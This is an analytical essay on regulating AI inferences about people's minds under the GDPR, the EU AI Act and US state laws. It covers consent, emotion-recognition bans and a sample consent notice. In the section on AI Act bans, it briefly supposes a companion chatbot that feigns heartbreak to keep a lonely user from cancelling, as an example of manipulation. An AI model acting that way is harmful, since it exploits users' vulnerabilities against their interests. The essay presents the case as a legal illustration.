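The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies published the Ethics Advice Mechanism statement *Governing neuro-AI* on 8 September 2026. The group gives the European Commission independent advice, which the Commission does not have to follow. The statement covers neuro-AI infrastructures, meaning the devices, models, cloud services and business practices that together collect, interpret and influence people's mental processes. It argues that governing individuals' data is too narrow a response to such systems.

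The group thinks neuro-AI differs fundamentally from conventional digital systems because it could infer hidden mental states, adapt to the person, personalise its influence and shape thinking through continuous feedback. A chatbot that remembers its users could do most of this without brain data. The group itself compares the potential of neuro-AI infrastructures to that of large language models, which makes it harder to justify limiting the rules to data from the nervous system.

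### Does brain measurement need its own rules?

Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because AI can learn so much about mental activity from other data. Solove also criticises definitions that cover only the central nervous system. This criticism is fair for Connecticut's law, but the California, Colorado and Montana definitions also include the peripheral nervous system. Victory points out that someone could infer a person's emotional state from heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech, and the result might reveal more than a direct measurement of the nervous system.

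*Beyond Neural Data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) proposes a wider category, cognitive biometric data, which includes neural data and data from other sensors on the body that can be used to infer mental states. It would cover data from a smartwatch or an eye tracker, but probably not the applicant's posts, which are not biometric.

Supporters of separate rules counter that brain measurement can be invasive and hard to refuse, and that a device that reads the brain may also act on it. Someone with an implant that controls tremors cannot simply take it off when the manufacturer changes its privacy policy. This argument is strong for implants but weaker for the headband. The applicant has to put the headband on and so knows that something is being measured. It is harder to refuse to have old posts read, because the employer can read them without telling anyone.

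A better argument for treating the headband differently is that people choose what they post but don't choose their brain activity. But the applicant chose to publish some posts, not a personality score, and may not have known that anyone could derive one. Brain decoding is also less involuntary than it sounds. Horiuchi cites Han and Chen, who argue that it depends on the task, on calibrating the system to the individual and on whether the person cooperates.

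Supporters also say that a boundary at the nervous system is easier to apply, because a regulator can see whether a device measured nerve activity. Horiuchi accepts that this has administrative value. But four states have written four different definitions, and Victory notes that typing also involves the nervous system, so a definition broad enough to cover everything of concern could cover ordinary typing. Legislators then add exclusions, which let companies obtain similar information by another route.

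The case for special protection is therefore strongest where the device is invasive or can change what the brain does. It isn't a good reason to give the second applicant less protection than the first.

### Horiuchi's trigger, questions and tiers

Horiuchi's answer is to use the same entry test for every source and let the differences count afterwards. The test has three parts:

- Technology produces or materially shapes a score, label, profile or similar output.
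- Someone presents or uses that output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is psychologically disposed.
- The output is linked, or could reasonably be linked, to an identifiable person.

The test can be met even if the output is inaccurate, and an employer could not avoid it by renaming the score "engagement" or "risk". It does not cover personalisation based only on choices a person has expressed, or one person's unaided impression of another.

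Seven questions then decide how strictly to treat the practice.

1. Does the entry test apply?
2. Does the system intervene on the person in a closed loop without consent?
3. Is the collection, inference or use hidden from the person?
4. Does the output feed into a major decision, for example about a job, insurance or health care?
5. Would refusing cause the person substantial disadvantage, with no equivalent alternative?
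6. Is there a reason for extra safeguards, such as invasive recording, continuous monitoring or a vulnerable person?
7. Could the system make a serious intervention error that is hard to reverse?

A closed loop here means that the system reads the person and uses the reading to alter an intervention, such as brain stimulation, with no independent human decision in between. The practice is presumptively banned if it works this way, the intervention can materially override or redirect what the person does or chooses, and the person has not consented.

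A practice is also banned if it meets three conditions. It must be hidden (question 3) or effectively impossible to refuse (question 5). It must concern what Horiuchi calls a core attribute, such as mental health, political commitment or a personality trait that reveals a vulnerability. And it must either feed into a major decision or exploit the person's weaknesses to manipulate them. Anyone who wants an exception has to prove legal authority, necessity and the lack of a less restrictive alternative, and obtain independent authorisation.

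Everything else goes into one of three tiers. Tier 1 has basic duties such as notice and deletion, and suits a mood diary that runs on the user's own phone. A yes to question 6 puts a practice in at least Tier 2, which adds explicit, renewable permission and tests of whether the inference is valid. A yes to question 4, 5 or 7 puts it in Tier 3, where an institution has to validate the system for the actual use, arrange independent review and, where feasible, offer an equivalent route without the inference.

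Horiuchi puts both versions of the employer's score in Tier 3 because both meet the entry test and feed into a hiring decision. The employer has no extra duties just because the headband is neural. If the employer used an implant instead, the score would stay in Tier 3, but the employer would also have to show that the implant was necessary and plan for its safe removal. The scheme therefore keeps the common test while preserving the strongest part of the case for special treatment.

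That classification leaves questions 3 and 5 unanswered, and the answers could change the result. If the employer scans old posts without telling the applicant, the answer to question 3 is yes, and the practice is presumptively banned if emotional instability counts as a vulnerability-revealing trait. A headband that the employer openly requires of every applicant could also be banned, under question 5, if the job is important to the applicant and there is no other way to apply. So the score stays in Tier 3 only if the employer discloses the test and lets people decline it, or if the trait is not a core attribute. Horiuchi says that not every personality estimate is a core attribute, so a regulator would have the difficult task of deciding whether emotional instability is one.

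The scheme also requires whoever runs the system to record the task, the calibration, the person's cooperation or resistance, the setting the system was designed for and any later changes. Horiuchi calls this duty interactional provenance. For the headband, the record would show whether the maker calibrated it on patients in a clinic and the employer then used it on nervous interviewees. For the posts, it would show how many there were and which prompt and model produced the score. The accuracy of Peters and Matz's estimates varied with the number of messages and with people's age and gender, so an applicant with a dozen old posts could use the record to argue that the score was unreliable.

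The most serious objection, according to Horiuchi, is that legislators could regulate harmful activities directly, as California did when it banned emotion inference at work, without defining a category of mental-state inference. Horiuchi agrees that such rules should take priority wherever they can define the harm, but argues that they come too late for a score that a company keeps, sells or combines with other records before anyone uses it to make a decision. That seems right for companies that sell scores to employers, but when an employer makes and uses its own score, a clear ban would do more for the applicant than seven questions that the employer answers about itself.

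The tiers are also untested. Horiuchi describes the thresholds as provisional legal design, and terms such as "substantial disadvantage" could let a company classify itself favourably. The proposal therefore depends on competent outside review, and Horiuchi argues that a country unable to provide it should not authorise the higher-risk uses.

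## What makes consent to inferences about one's mind valid?

A company that wants to record that the woman with the sick-leave note may be depressed will usually need her explicit consent, because that entry is health data. It might be able to record her attention span on another legal ground, since consent is only one of six in the GDPR, according to the consultancy Aphaia's *EDPB published GDPR consent guidelines* (2020). When a company does rely on consent, Article 4 requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 7 adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and Article 9 that consent for special-category data, such as health data, must be explicit. The main official guidance is *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators.

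These conditions are fairly easy to meet when a company asks for a phone number and explains how it will use the number, but much harder to meet when the company infers something the person never supplied.

### Can she refuse?

Consent is free only if a person can refuse without losing something they need. Article 7(4) of the GDPR gives great weight to whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. The EDPB objects on this ground to cookie walls, which block a website until the visitor accepts cookies, according to the National Law Review. A chatbot can edit a note to a manager without knowing whether the writer feels under pressure, so if the company refuses to edit it until the writer agrees to mood inference, that agreement is probably invalid. A companion chatbot is a harder case, because some users want it to notice their moods,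 and the company could argue that the inference is part of the service.

Now suppose her employer supplies the chatbot. Recital 43 of the GDPR rules out consent where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller. Even if the employer lets her decline, she may expect her manager to notice and wonder what she is hiding. At a minimum, valid consent would require that the tool work equally well without the inference and that her managers be unable to see who had refused.

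A patient whose clinic offers a mood-tracking app as part of treatment may similarly worry that refusing will look uncooperative. The clinic can ease this worry by offering the same treatment with ordinary questionnaires instead of the app.

### Which inferences, and for what?

Consent has to be for "one or more specific purposes". Adjusting the tone of replies to work messages is a specific purpose, but "understanding you better" is not, because it excludes nothing. This is a problem for a general user model, which collects whatever it can about a person in case the information proves useful.

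In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a borrower gives her name and address for a loan, and the lender's AI agent infers that she is a woman living in a small town. The paper argues that an unrequested inference of a protected trait is processing for a purpose she was never told about, so it is unlawful whether or not it is also discriminatory. The paper relies on India's data protection act, and India's data protection board has not yet ruled on this argument. The argument also fits the GDPR, which ties consent to purposes too.

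Informed consent raises a different difficulty, because the company cannot list every conclusion its system might reach. *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (Rantos, 2024), written by one of the CJEU's legal advisers, describes an example from a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems. Schrems accepted Facebook's new terms in 2018. He had spoken publicly about being gay but had put nothing about it on his profile. He says he kept receiving advertisements aimed at gay people, and invitations to events for them, based on an analysis of his interests. A notice about personalised advertising would hardly have led him to expect that.

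Rantos advised the court that the GDPR does not allow a platform to use personal data for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. This follows from data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use only the data its purpose requires. The rule applies whatever the legal ground for processing, so even valid consent would not authorise a profile that grows indefinitely.

### A clear yes, and an express one for health

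Unambiguous consent needs a statement or a clear affirmative action. The CJEU held in Planet49 (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not enough, and a slider set to "on" by default fails for the same reason, according to Global Compliance News' *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020). The EDPB does not accept scrolling or swiping either. A chatbot company therefore cannot use the easiest design, switching inference on for everybody and treating continued typing as agreement, because typing shows only that the user wants an answer. The company must also be able to prove that the user agreed, so it needs a record of what the user saw and did.

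Explicit consent also requires her to make an express statement, for example by ticking an empty box beside a sentence that names both the health information and the purpose. This is hard to obtain in time. Her note mentions a fever without anyone having asked about her health, and a pipeline like the Reflective Layer's rates the sensitivity of an inference only after making it, when the processing has already happened.

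A company that reads whole conversations can therefore either get explicit consent to the sensitive kinds of inference before it starts, or instruct the system to skip them and test whether it does. In some areas explicit consent may not be enough, because Article 9 lets EU or national law provide that it does not lift the ban.

### Withdrawal when the profile stays behind

If a user can switch the inference on with one tap, she must be able to switch it off about as easily. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so if she consents in March and withdraws in June, the company still acted lawfully when it drew inferences in April. But keeping those inferences in July is further processing, and she can require the company to erase them under Article 17 of the GDPR unless it has another legal ground.

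A company can easily erase a separate entry such as "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick". Erasing it is harder once a background process has merged it with twenty other things in a prose summary, and harder still once an advertiser has a copy. The general user model links every proposition to the observations behind it, so a company could trace what to remove. Without such links, the company would probably have to delete the whole summary and rebuild it from whatever information the user still allows it to use.

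### Solove's argument that inference defeats notice and consent

Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that these difficulties cannot be fixed. Most privacy laws try to give people control by having companies describe the data they collect and letting people decide whether to agree. Inferred data fall outside that description, so people's decisions do not cover them, and Solove calls the resulting consent a "farce". The essay's main example is the American retailer Target. According to a 2012 report, Target was predicting pregnancy from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins, while shoppers thought they were revealing only what they had bought.

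The essay also claims that companies can hardly tell which data to treat as sensitive, because they can derive sensitive facts from ordinary data. Häuselmann thinks another version of this claim is exaggerated. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies of what can be inferred, and research that used Facebook likes to predict people's race, political party and drug use. Given two people, one from each group, the model could tell them apart 95% of the time for race, 85% for political party and 65% for drug use. A coin toss would score 50%, so the result for drug use is weak.

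Engelmann and Nissenbaum were answering an earlier version of this argument, which Solove made in 2023. They call it "privacy nihilism" to give up on categories of data because AI can supposedly infer anything. To predict political orientation, they explain, developers typically collect every available detail about users who state their politics openly, train a model to find patterns, and apply it to users who have said nothing. The model measures how closely someone resembles the users who stated their politics, not what that person believes.

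This is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it is a weaker defence of consent. A shopper whom Target wrongly labelled pregnant did not agree to the label either, and it still counts as health data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that rules cannot rest on the type of data alone. They favour contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting, including who receives the information and why. The woman mentioned her fever to get help with a note, and the norms of that setting don't obviously cover a profile of how she copes at work.

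A better answer to Solove's first claim is that consent need only cover what a particular company does infer, which the company controls by writing the prompts, choosing the categories and deciding what to store. It is true that nobody can list everything that AI could infer from a chat history. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, makes a related point, that people cannot anticipate which harmless-looking data will need protection. But a company that promises in its notice to infer only signs of work stress doesn't have to predict what else the AI could infer, because it has committed not to infer it. Solove's argument remains strong against open-ended profiling, and against companies that keep raw messages for some later model to analyze.

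Solove would put more of the burden on companies. In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, Solove and Hartzog (2024) argue that giving individuals more rights to manage their data won't solve their powerlessness. Shifting the burden to companies, however, raises the problem of auditing them. Tris Simondsen, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), agreed that user control is dead but asked how anyone could formally audit what an autonomous AI infers. A company's promise to infer only work stress needs the same kind of audit.

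### Does disclosing a fact give up what follows from it?

Suppose the woman validly agreed to let the company keep her messages. Philosophers disagree about whether she would still have any claim over what it works out from them.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that she would not. Under Mainz's Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this reveals kidney failure. Tom infers the kidney failure, and it seems odd to say that he has wronged Smith. In another, Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, learns that owners of that truck tend to vote Republican, and concludes that Jones very likely does too, although Jones wanted to keep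 his politics private.

The reasoning is that if every step was legitimate, it is hard to see how a wrong could have occurred. Mainz adds that most writers on privacy think merely knowing something about a person cannot violate their rights. If this is correct, privacy law probably should not cover inferences from properly obtained data.

Mainz was partly replying to *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018), which starts from a real case of mood inference. In 2014 the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted the author's followers. The app did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. Samaritans argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but it closed the app nine days after launch, following a public outcry.

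Rumbold and Wilson hold that nobody can waive a right without meaning to. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage donations to research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher, Brian, works out that she has the disorder and tells the newspapers. On their view, Annabel waived her right to privacy over the DNA sequence but not over the disorder, so Brian violates her rights.

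Mainz has two replies. The first is that consent depends partly on what a person communicates, and people can communicate more than they intend. The second is that the opposing view is too demanding. If Tim knew that he could not help guessing Jones's politics from his truck, he would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones talked about the truck. Rumbold and Wilson concede that Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's privacy by deducing her condition from her stories at a party. But they say that the duty not to infer lapses when a person can't help drawing the conclusion, and applies only where there is reason to think the other person would want the information kept private.

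These objections depend on how human minds work. Tim may be unable to stop himself from guessing, but a company has to build a pipeline, pay to run it and store the results, so it can comply with a duty not to infer by leaving the pipeline off. Mainz also concedes that if Tom had asked about the dialysis knowing what the answer would reveal, and knowing that Smith did not realise this and would object, he might have obtained the information by deception, in which case the principle would not apply. A company that invites people to chat while planning to infer their moods without telling them is close to that case. The principle also covers only making an inference, and Mainz allows that using one, for instance to manipulate voters, may be wrong.

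Hanin (2022) takes a middle position in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*. People can lose privacy rights by carelessness, for example by repeatedly sending sensitive emails without checking the address, but only if they knew or should have known of a fairly substantial risk, failed to take reasonable precautions, and would now place an undue burden on others by insisting on privacy. On this account, giving up a fact does not mean giving up everything others could infer from it, especially if the inference is sensitive and hard to predict. The woman would probably keep her claim, because she had little reason to expect a note about a fever to produce an entry about work pressure, and asking her first is not an undue burden on the company.

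The GDPR supports Mainz's critics, because it treats drawing an inference about someone as processing that needs its own legal ground. Rumbold and Wilson's theory is narrower than the GDPR in one respect, because it excludes judgements of character from the right to privacy. They argue that whether someone is wise or modest is for other people to decide. Their theory might therefore not cover a profile entry calling the woman conscientious, but it would cover one saying that she feels under pressure.

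None of these positions helps the people she mentions. If she complains about her manager, the system may conclude that the manager is a bully, and she cannot consent on the manager's behalf. Philosophers call such cases privacy dependencies (Munch and Mainz, *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*). These dependencies are common. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, a study by Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), about a quarter of the inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them", and the system could not always tell which.

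### Repairs, and what they cost in attention

Radway and colleagues gave 465 people an app that sent their contacts, calendar, location and ten photos to a language model and then showed them its conclusions. The model correctly inferred that one participant had ADHD and took Concerta for it. The participants rated 49% of the inferences completely accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate.

Radway and colleagues recommend asking separately about access to raw data and about inferring sensitive traits from it. Asking about each of the Reflective Layer's six categories of inference would take little attention, since people would answer six questions once. But the categories are vague, since "health" covers both a cold and a trauma disorder. The study's consent form described the kinds of inference the app might make, yet participants became less comfortable giving apps access to their data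 after they saw the actual results. So the paper also suggests that phones show people a preview of the inferences, ideally made on the phone itself, before an app gets any data. Reading the preview would take a few minutes per app, and it can show only what the current model infers from the current data.

Another proposal is to ask for consent each time the system makes an inference. The Reflective Layer produced about 411 inferences per participant, so answering at ten seconds per question would take more than an hour. Asking only about sensitive inferences would take less time. In the phone study, medical conditions, mental health, reproductive health, politics, religion and sexual orientation together made up no more than a fifth of the total. The same share of 411 would be at most about 80 questions, or 14 minutes.

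Asking at that moment is also too late. A message like "You may be depressed. May we save this?" shows that the company has already made the inference, and it may upset the reader. Asking before the system looks for signs of depression avoids this.

Dynamic consent comes from medical research, particularly from biobanks, which store samples for studies that nobody has designed yet. Instead of signing one broad form, participants get an online account where they can answer researchers' questions about each new study and change earlier answers. A chatbot company could likewise ask permission for each new type of inference, let users change earlier answers, and let old permissions expire. Horiuchi's second tier also uses explicit, renewable permission. With five permissions renewed every six months, a user would face ten questions a year from one company. That is bearable, but few people use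 only one company's services. Some will stop answering, and for consent to stay valid, an unanswered renewal has to end the permission.

Mood tracking by phone, which researchers call digital phenotyping, shows why consent needs to be renewed. The phone collects data in the background, so a patient may agree while well and then forget about it. The software reveals the most during a relapse, when she may least want to be watched or be least able to decide whether to allow it. Regular reminders keep her consent current, but each one interrupts her and reminds her that she is ill. She can settle some questions in advance, such as whom the app may alert and when, provided that she can still switch it off during a relapse.

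### Two notices for the woman with the sick-leave note

Here is a notice that fails:

> **We're getting to know you!** We use your conversations to understand you better and personalize your experience. By continuing to chat, you accept this and our Privacy Policy. You can change your preferences in your account settings.

She cannot refuse and keep the chatbot, so her consent is not free. The notice doesn't tell her that the company will draw conclusions about her feelings, and "more personal" could cover anything from a friendlier tone to advertising. Continuing to chat is not an affirmative act of consent. The notice never mentions health, so her consent doesn't cover the entry about working while sick. Withdrawing consent through the account settings is also harder than "accepting", which only required her to do nothing.

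A notice that passes might read:

> **May we look for signs of work stress in your messages?**
>
> If you agree, our system will read what you write about your job and note signs that you are stressed, overworked or exhausted. These notes are guesses and may be wrong. They may reveal things about your health, for example that you worked while ill.
>
> We will use the notes only to adjust the tone of our replies to you. We will not share them with your employer or with advertisers, and we delete each one after 30 days.
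>
> The chatbot will help you with your writing either way. You can see the notes, or turn this off, from the top of any chat. If you turn it off, we delete them all.
>
> ☐ I agree that the company may infer information about my stress and health from my messages for this purpose.
>
> **Save my choice** | **No thanks**

This notice specifies the kind of inference, a single purpose and a time limit. The box starts unticked, refusing takes one tap, and the chatbot still edits her emails if she declines. Its last sentence is an express statement about health, as Article 9 requires. The notice takes most of a minute to read, which is reasonable for one decision but not for twenty.

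Her consent would stay valid only as long as the company kept to what she had agreed to. It would not cover an entry about her politics or the use of the stress notes for advertising. The same wording would probably not produce valid consent if her employer displayed it, because she could not be sure that saying no was safe.

### Opt-out in the United States

Most comprehensive state privacy laws in the US let a company handle ordinary personal data without asking first, but it usually needs consent to handle sensitive data. A resident can usually opt out of the sale of her data, of targeted advertising and of profiling for significant decisions. The company could therefore infer that she feels under pressure at work and soften its replies without asking her, and in many states she would have no right to object. It could also start using the inference for targeted advertising immediately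 and continue until she opted out.

Germany's Federal Supreme Court held in May 2020 that opt-out consent is not valid for cookies that build advertising profiles, according to the National Law Review.

Colorado is stricter than most states about inferences. *Privacy by proxy*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the state's category of "sensitive data inferences", such as inferring someone's religion from location records that show a visit to a mosque. A company that lacks consent must delete these inferences within hours. The rule could cover a chatbot's note about a fever, but probably not one that mentions only stress.

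Solove thinks opt-in and opt-out consent both fail because most people don't read privacy notices and can't judge the risks. But if a chatbot user ignores every notice, an opt-in rule that regulators enforce prevents the company from keeping a profile of her stress, while an opt-out rule lets it keep one for as long as she uses the chatbot.

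## When does consent not decide whether the inference is allowed?

Suppose the woman with the sick-leave note ticks the box on the better of the two notices, and her consent meets every GDPR condition. The company may still be breaking the law, because the EU's AI Act bans some practices even when the person agrees to them. If she leaves the box empty, the company may have another legal ground for drawing the inference. In New York or California, it may have to watch for signs that she is suicidal whether or not she consents.

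### The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans marketing or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain it, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). The Commission announced that it would expand enforcement of the Act from 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

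Consent is not among the exceptions to the emotion ban, and the July 2026 amendments suggest that this is deliberate. They added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people, which does not apply if the person has given explicit consent (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They did not add a consent exception to the emotion ban, which appears a few lines below.

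The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give two reasons for the ban, both from recital 44 of the Act. Employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring, and the science is weak, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The first explains why an employee's consent counts for little. The second would apply even if she consented freely, because her consent does not make the system more accurate.

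Under the guidelines, "workplace" includes a home office or a car, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. A call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices, but it may track its customers' anger. It may also use emotion recognition to train an employee, provided that the results never reach human resources and cannot affect her promotion. The ban covers emotion recognition in a language app if a school requires the app, but not if a student chooses it herself.

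The guidelines read both exceptions narrowly:

- **Medical reasons** cover treatment with certified medical devices, and help for people with disabilities, such as a tool that assists an autistic employee. They do not cover monitoring general wellbeing. A system that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains illegal.
- **Safety reasons** cover threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer could measure anxiety in someone who works with dangerous chemicals if the anxiety itself created a specific danger, but could not then use the readings to assess her performance.

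Even when an exception applies, the employer has to show that nothing less intrusive would work. According to a footnote, these systems also need consent under data protection law, which an employee can seldom give freely.

Pain and fatigue are physical states under the Act, so a camera that notices a lorry driver falling asleep is outside the ban altogether.

### Why written text mostly escapes

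The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission reads it as covering only systems that use such data. The Commission takes this condition from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", which infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", so that all the Act's emotion rules have a similar scope. It concludes that the ban does not cover software that infers emotions from the content of written text.

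On the Commission's reading, the AI Act does not ban a chatbot supplied by the employer from inferring that the woman is under stress from the words of her sick-leave note. It does ban the chatbot from inferring the same thing from the rhythm of her typing, because the guidelines count keystrokes as biometric data. This is an odd result, since it gives employers a reason to analyse the words, which probably reveal more.

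There is a respectable argument that the Commission is wrong. The legislators defined "emotion recognition system" but did not use the term in the ban, and the imbalance of power is the same whatever data the employer analyses. In the Commission's favour, recital 44 refers to biometric data when describing the risk of discrimination, and a broad reading could cover any office software that labels an email as angry. The guidelines are not binding, so only the CJEU can settle the point. Until it does, regulators will probably follow the Commission.

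Unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, the AI Act does not require biometric data to identify anyone, so it covers a camera that rates unidentified shoppers' expressions.

Article 5(1)(g) also applies only to biometric data. It bans sorting individuals by such data to infer their politics, religion, sexual orientation or certain other traits. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that categorising people by their social media activity is not biometric categorisation. A system may not infer from the woman's face that she leans left, but this ban does not stop it from inferring this from her complaint about sick pay.

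### Bans that also cover text

Three other bans do not depend on biometric data. They apply to what someone does with an inference rather than to the inference itself.

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that inferred loneliness from a user's messages and pretended to be heartbroken whenever he tried to cancel would look manipulative, but the cost of one more month's subscription is probably not significant harm. If the pretence persuaded him to stop seeing his therapist, the harm might be significant.

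Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", again with significant harm as a condition. Grief, loneliness and a bad week at work are not on that list. A depressive illness might count as a disability, but a passing low mood almost certainly would not. This leaves a gap for systems that infer what people think and feel, because they can detect passing states that older forms of marketing could not.

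The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) can apply to inferred profiles, because it covers evaluating people over a period of time based on their behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted" personality characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. If a landlord turned the woman down because of an anxiety score built from two years of her chats, the ban could apply even though the score used no measurements of her body.

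Consent is not an exception to any of the three. It could still matter as evidence, since a company that explained exactly what it was doing would be harder to accuse of deception.

### Emotion recognition outside work and school

Where the emotion ban does not apply, the AI Act generally permits emotion recognition from biometric data but attaches duties to it. Since 2 August 2026, whoever uses such a system has had to tell the people exposed to it, including children, that it is in use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a pop-up that tells players, before a computer game starts, that a camera is capturing their emotions. The notice must come no later than the first exposure. It need not explain why the system is running, although data protection law may require that separately.

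The notice tells the player what is happening, but the company still needs a legal basis under the GDPR for the system to be lawful.

These systems are also high-risk, which will bring heavier duties such as risk management and human oversight. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems count a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood among them, even if only the wearer sees the result. They do not class text-based AI companions as high-risk in themselves, but a companion that infers feelings from a user's voice or video calls could qualify.

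The heavier duties were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems because, according to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by that date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and later units of the same model are also exempt. This could exempt the maker of a mood-tracking watch for years if the design stays the same. It should help a chatbot company less, because chatbots change so often.

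### The police exceptions

The ban on emotion recognition does not cover the police, except when they act as employers. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that also covered law enforcement and border management, but the final Act left both out. Digital rights groups, including Access Now and EDRi, criticised the omission. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities had called for a general ban with narrow exceptions, such as for health.

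The critics' main argument is that if an employee needs protection because she cannot easily refuse her employer, then a suspect in an interview room or an asylum seeker at a border, who has even less power to refuse, needs it more. The Commission's draft guidelines describe body cameras that analyse gait, posture and faces to flag people who may be about to fight, and acknowledge that emotion recognition has limited reliability. When such a camera is wrong, an officer may use force on someone who was only frightened.

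The police are also partly exempt from giving notice. The European Commission says they may use emotion recognition without telling people if the general rules on police powers permit it, subject to safeguards, whereas exceptions to the other transparency duties in Article 50 require a law that explicitly authorises use without notice. Because police forces are public authorities, systems intended for them that are already in use by December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to meet the high-risk requirements, unless their design changes significantly sooner.

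Supporters of the exceptions can answer that telling a suspect about a covert investigation would end it, and that a warning of violence could protect an officer or a bystander. The first point justifies secrecy in particular investigations but does little to justify it on routine patrols, where a visible notice on the camera would do no harm. The second depends on the warnings being right, which is the most doubtful part of the argument. Separately, the Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and EU law allows the police to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary.

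### Lawful inference without consent

Article 6 of the GDPR lists five grounds for processing personal data besides consent: a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and the controller's legitimate interests. A chatbot that detects distress will usually need an Article 9 exception as well, since distress often reveals something about health.

**Contract** covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to something integral to the service, as the CJEU held in Meta v Bundeskartellamt. An app sold as a mood coach might meet that test. But Article 9 has no exception for ordinary commercial contracts, so even that app needs explicit consent before it records signs of depression.

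**Legitimate interests** are more flexible. The processing has to be necessary, and the balance of interests depends partly on what the person would reasonably expect. The person can also object. The case for relying on this ground is strong if a system softens one reply because a user sounds tired and then stores nothing, but weak if it keeps six months of stress scores. Like contract, this ground fails if the inference is about health.

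The **vital interests** exception in Article 9 applies to a suicidal user only if they are physically or legally incapable of giving consent. It would fit somebody who has taken an overdose and stopped responding, but someone who is typing messages can usually still answer a request for consent. It is also difficult to see how the exception could justify scanning everyone's conversations, when almost none of those people are in danger.

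Two further exceptions in Article 9 could apply, but both are limited. The first covers data that a person has manifestly made public. It excludes private chats and gives only limited freedom to use public posts. In a case brought by Schrems, the CJEU held in 2024 that his public statement about his sexual orientation did not allow Facebook to process other data about it for advertising. The second covers health care. It would suit a clinic that monitors patients' moods under the responsibility of a professional bound by secrecy, but not a general chatbot company, which has no such professional.

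That leaves substantial public interest, which applies only if EU or national law provides for it. The UK, for example, kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 permits processing without consent to protect children and adults at risk from physical, mental or emotional harm, for instance where asking for consent would undermine the protection. For adults, the controller needs reasonable cause to suspect that the person is at risk and unable to protect themselves. This requirement fits a company deciding how to respond to an alarming message better than it fits the scanning that found the message.

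In the EU, a chatbot company should therefore get explicit consent before running a separate distress detector on every conversation, or wait for legislation. This result is uncomfortable because few people would want a company to ignore a user who writes that he plans to kill himself.

### Laws that require detection

New York and California instead require AI companion operators to have protocols for responding to suicidal users. Under New York's law, in force since November 2025, the protocol must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm "expressed by a user" and refer that user to crisis services. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, it must include a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. As enacted, SB 243 also requires operators to report from July 2027 how many referrals they made, without any personal information, and lets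 injured users sue.

Under both laws, as passed in 2025, a company's duty depends on what the user expresses. A company can comply by responding to "I don't want to be alive any more", and need not estimate the suicide risk of someone who has written only about football. This is much closer to reading what a person said than to inferring what they left out. But people in crisis often speak indirectly, so a detector still has to interpret their words.

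China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, went further in draft rules on human-like AI services that it published in December 2025. The draft would require providers to be able to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly said he was going to kill himself, a human would have to take over the conversation and notify his guardian or emergency contact. Few users say that they are dependent on a chatbot, so a provider would have to infer it from how often, how long and how intimately they talk.

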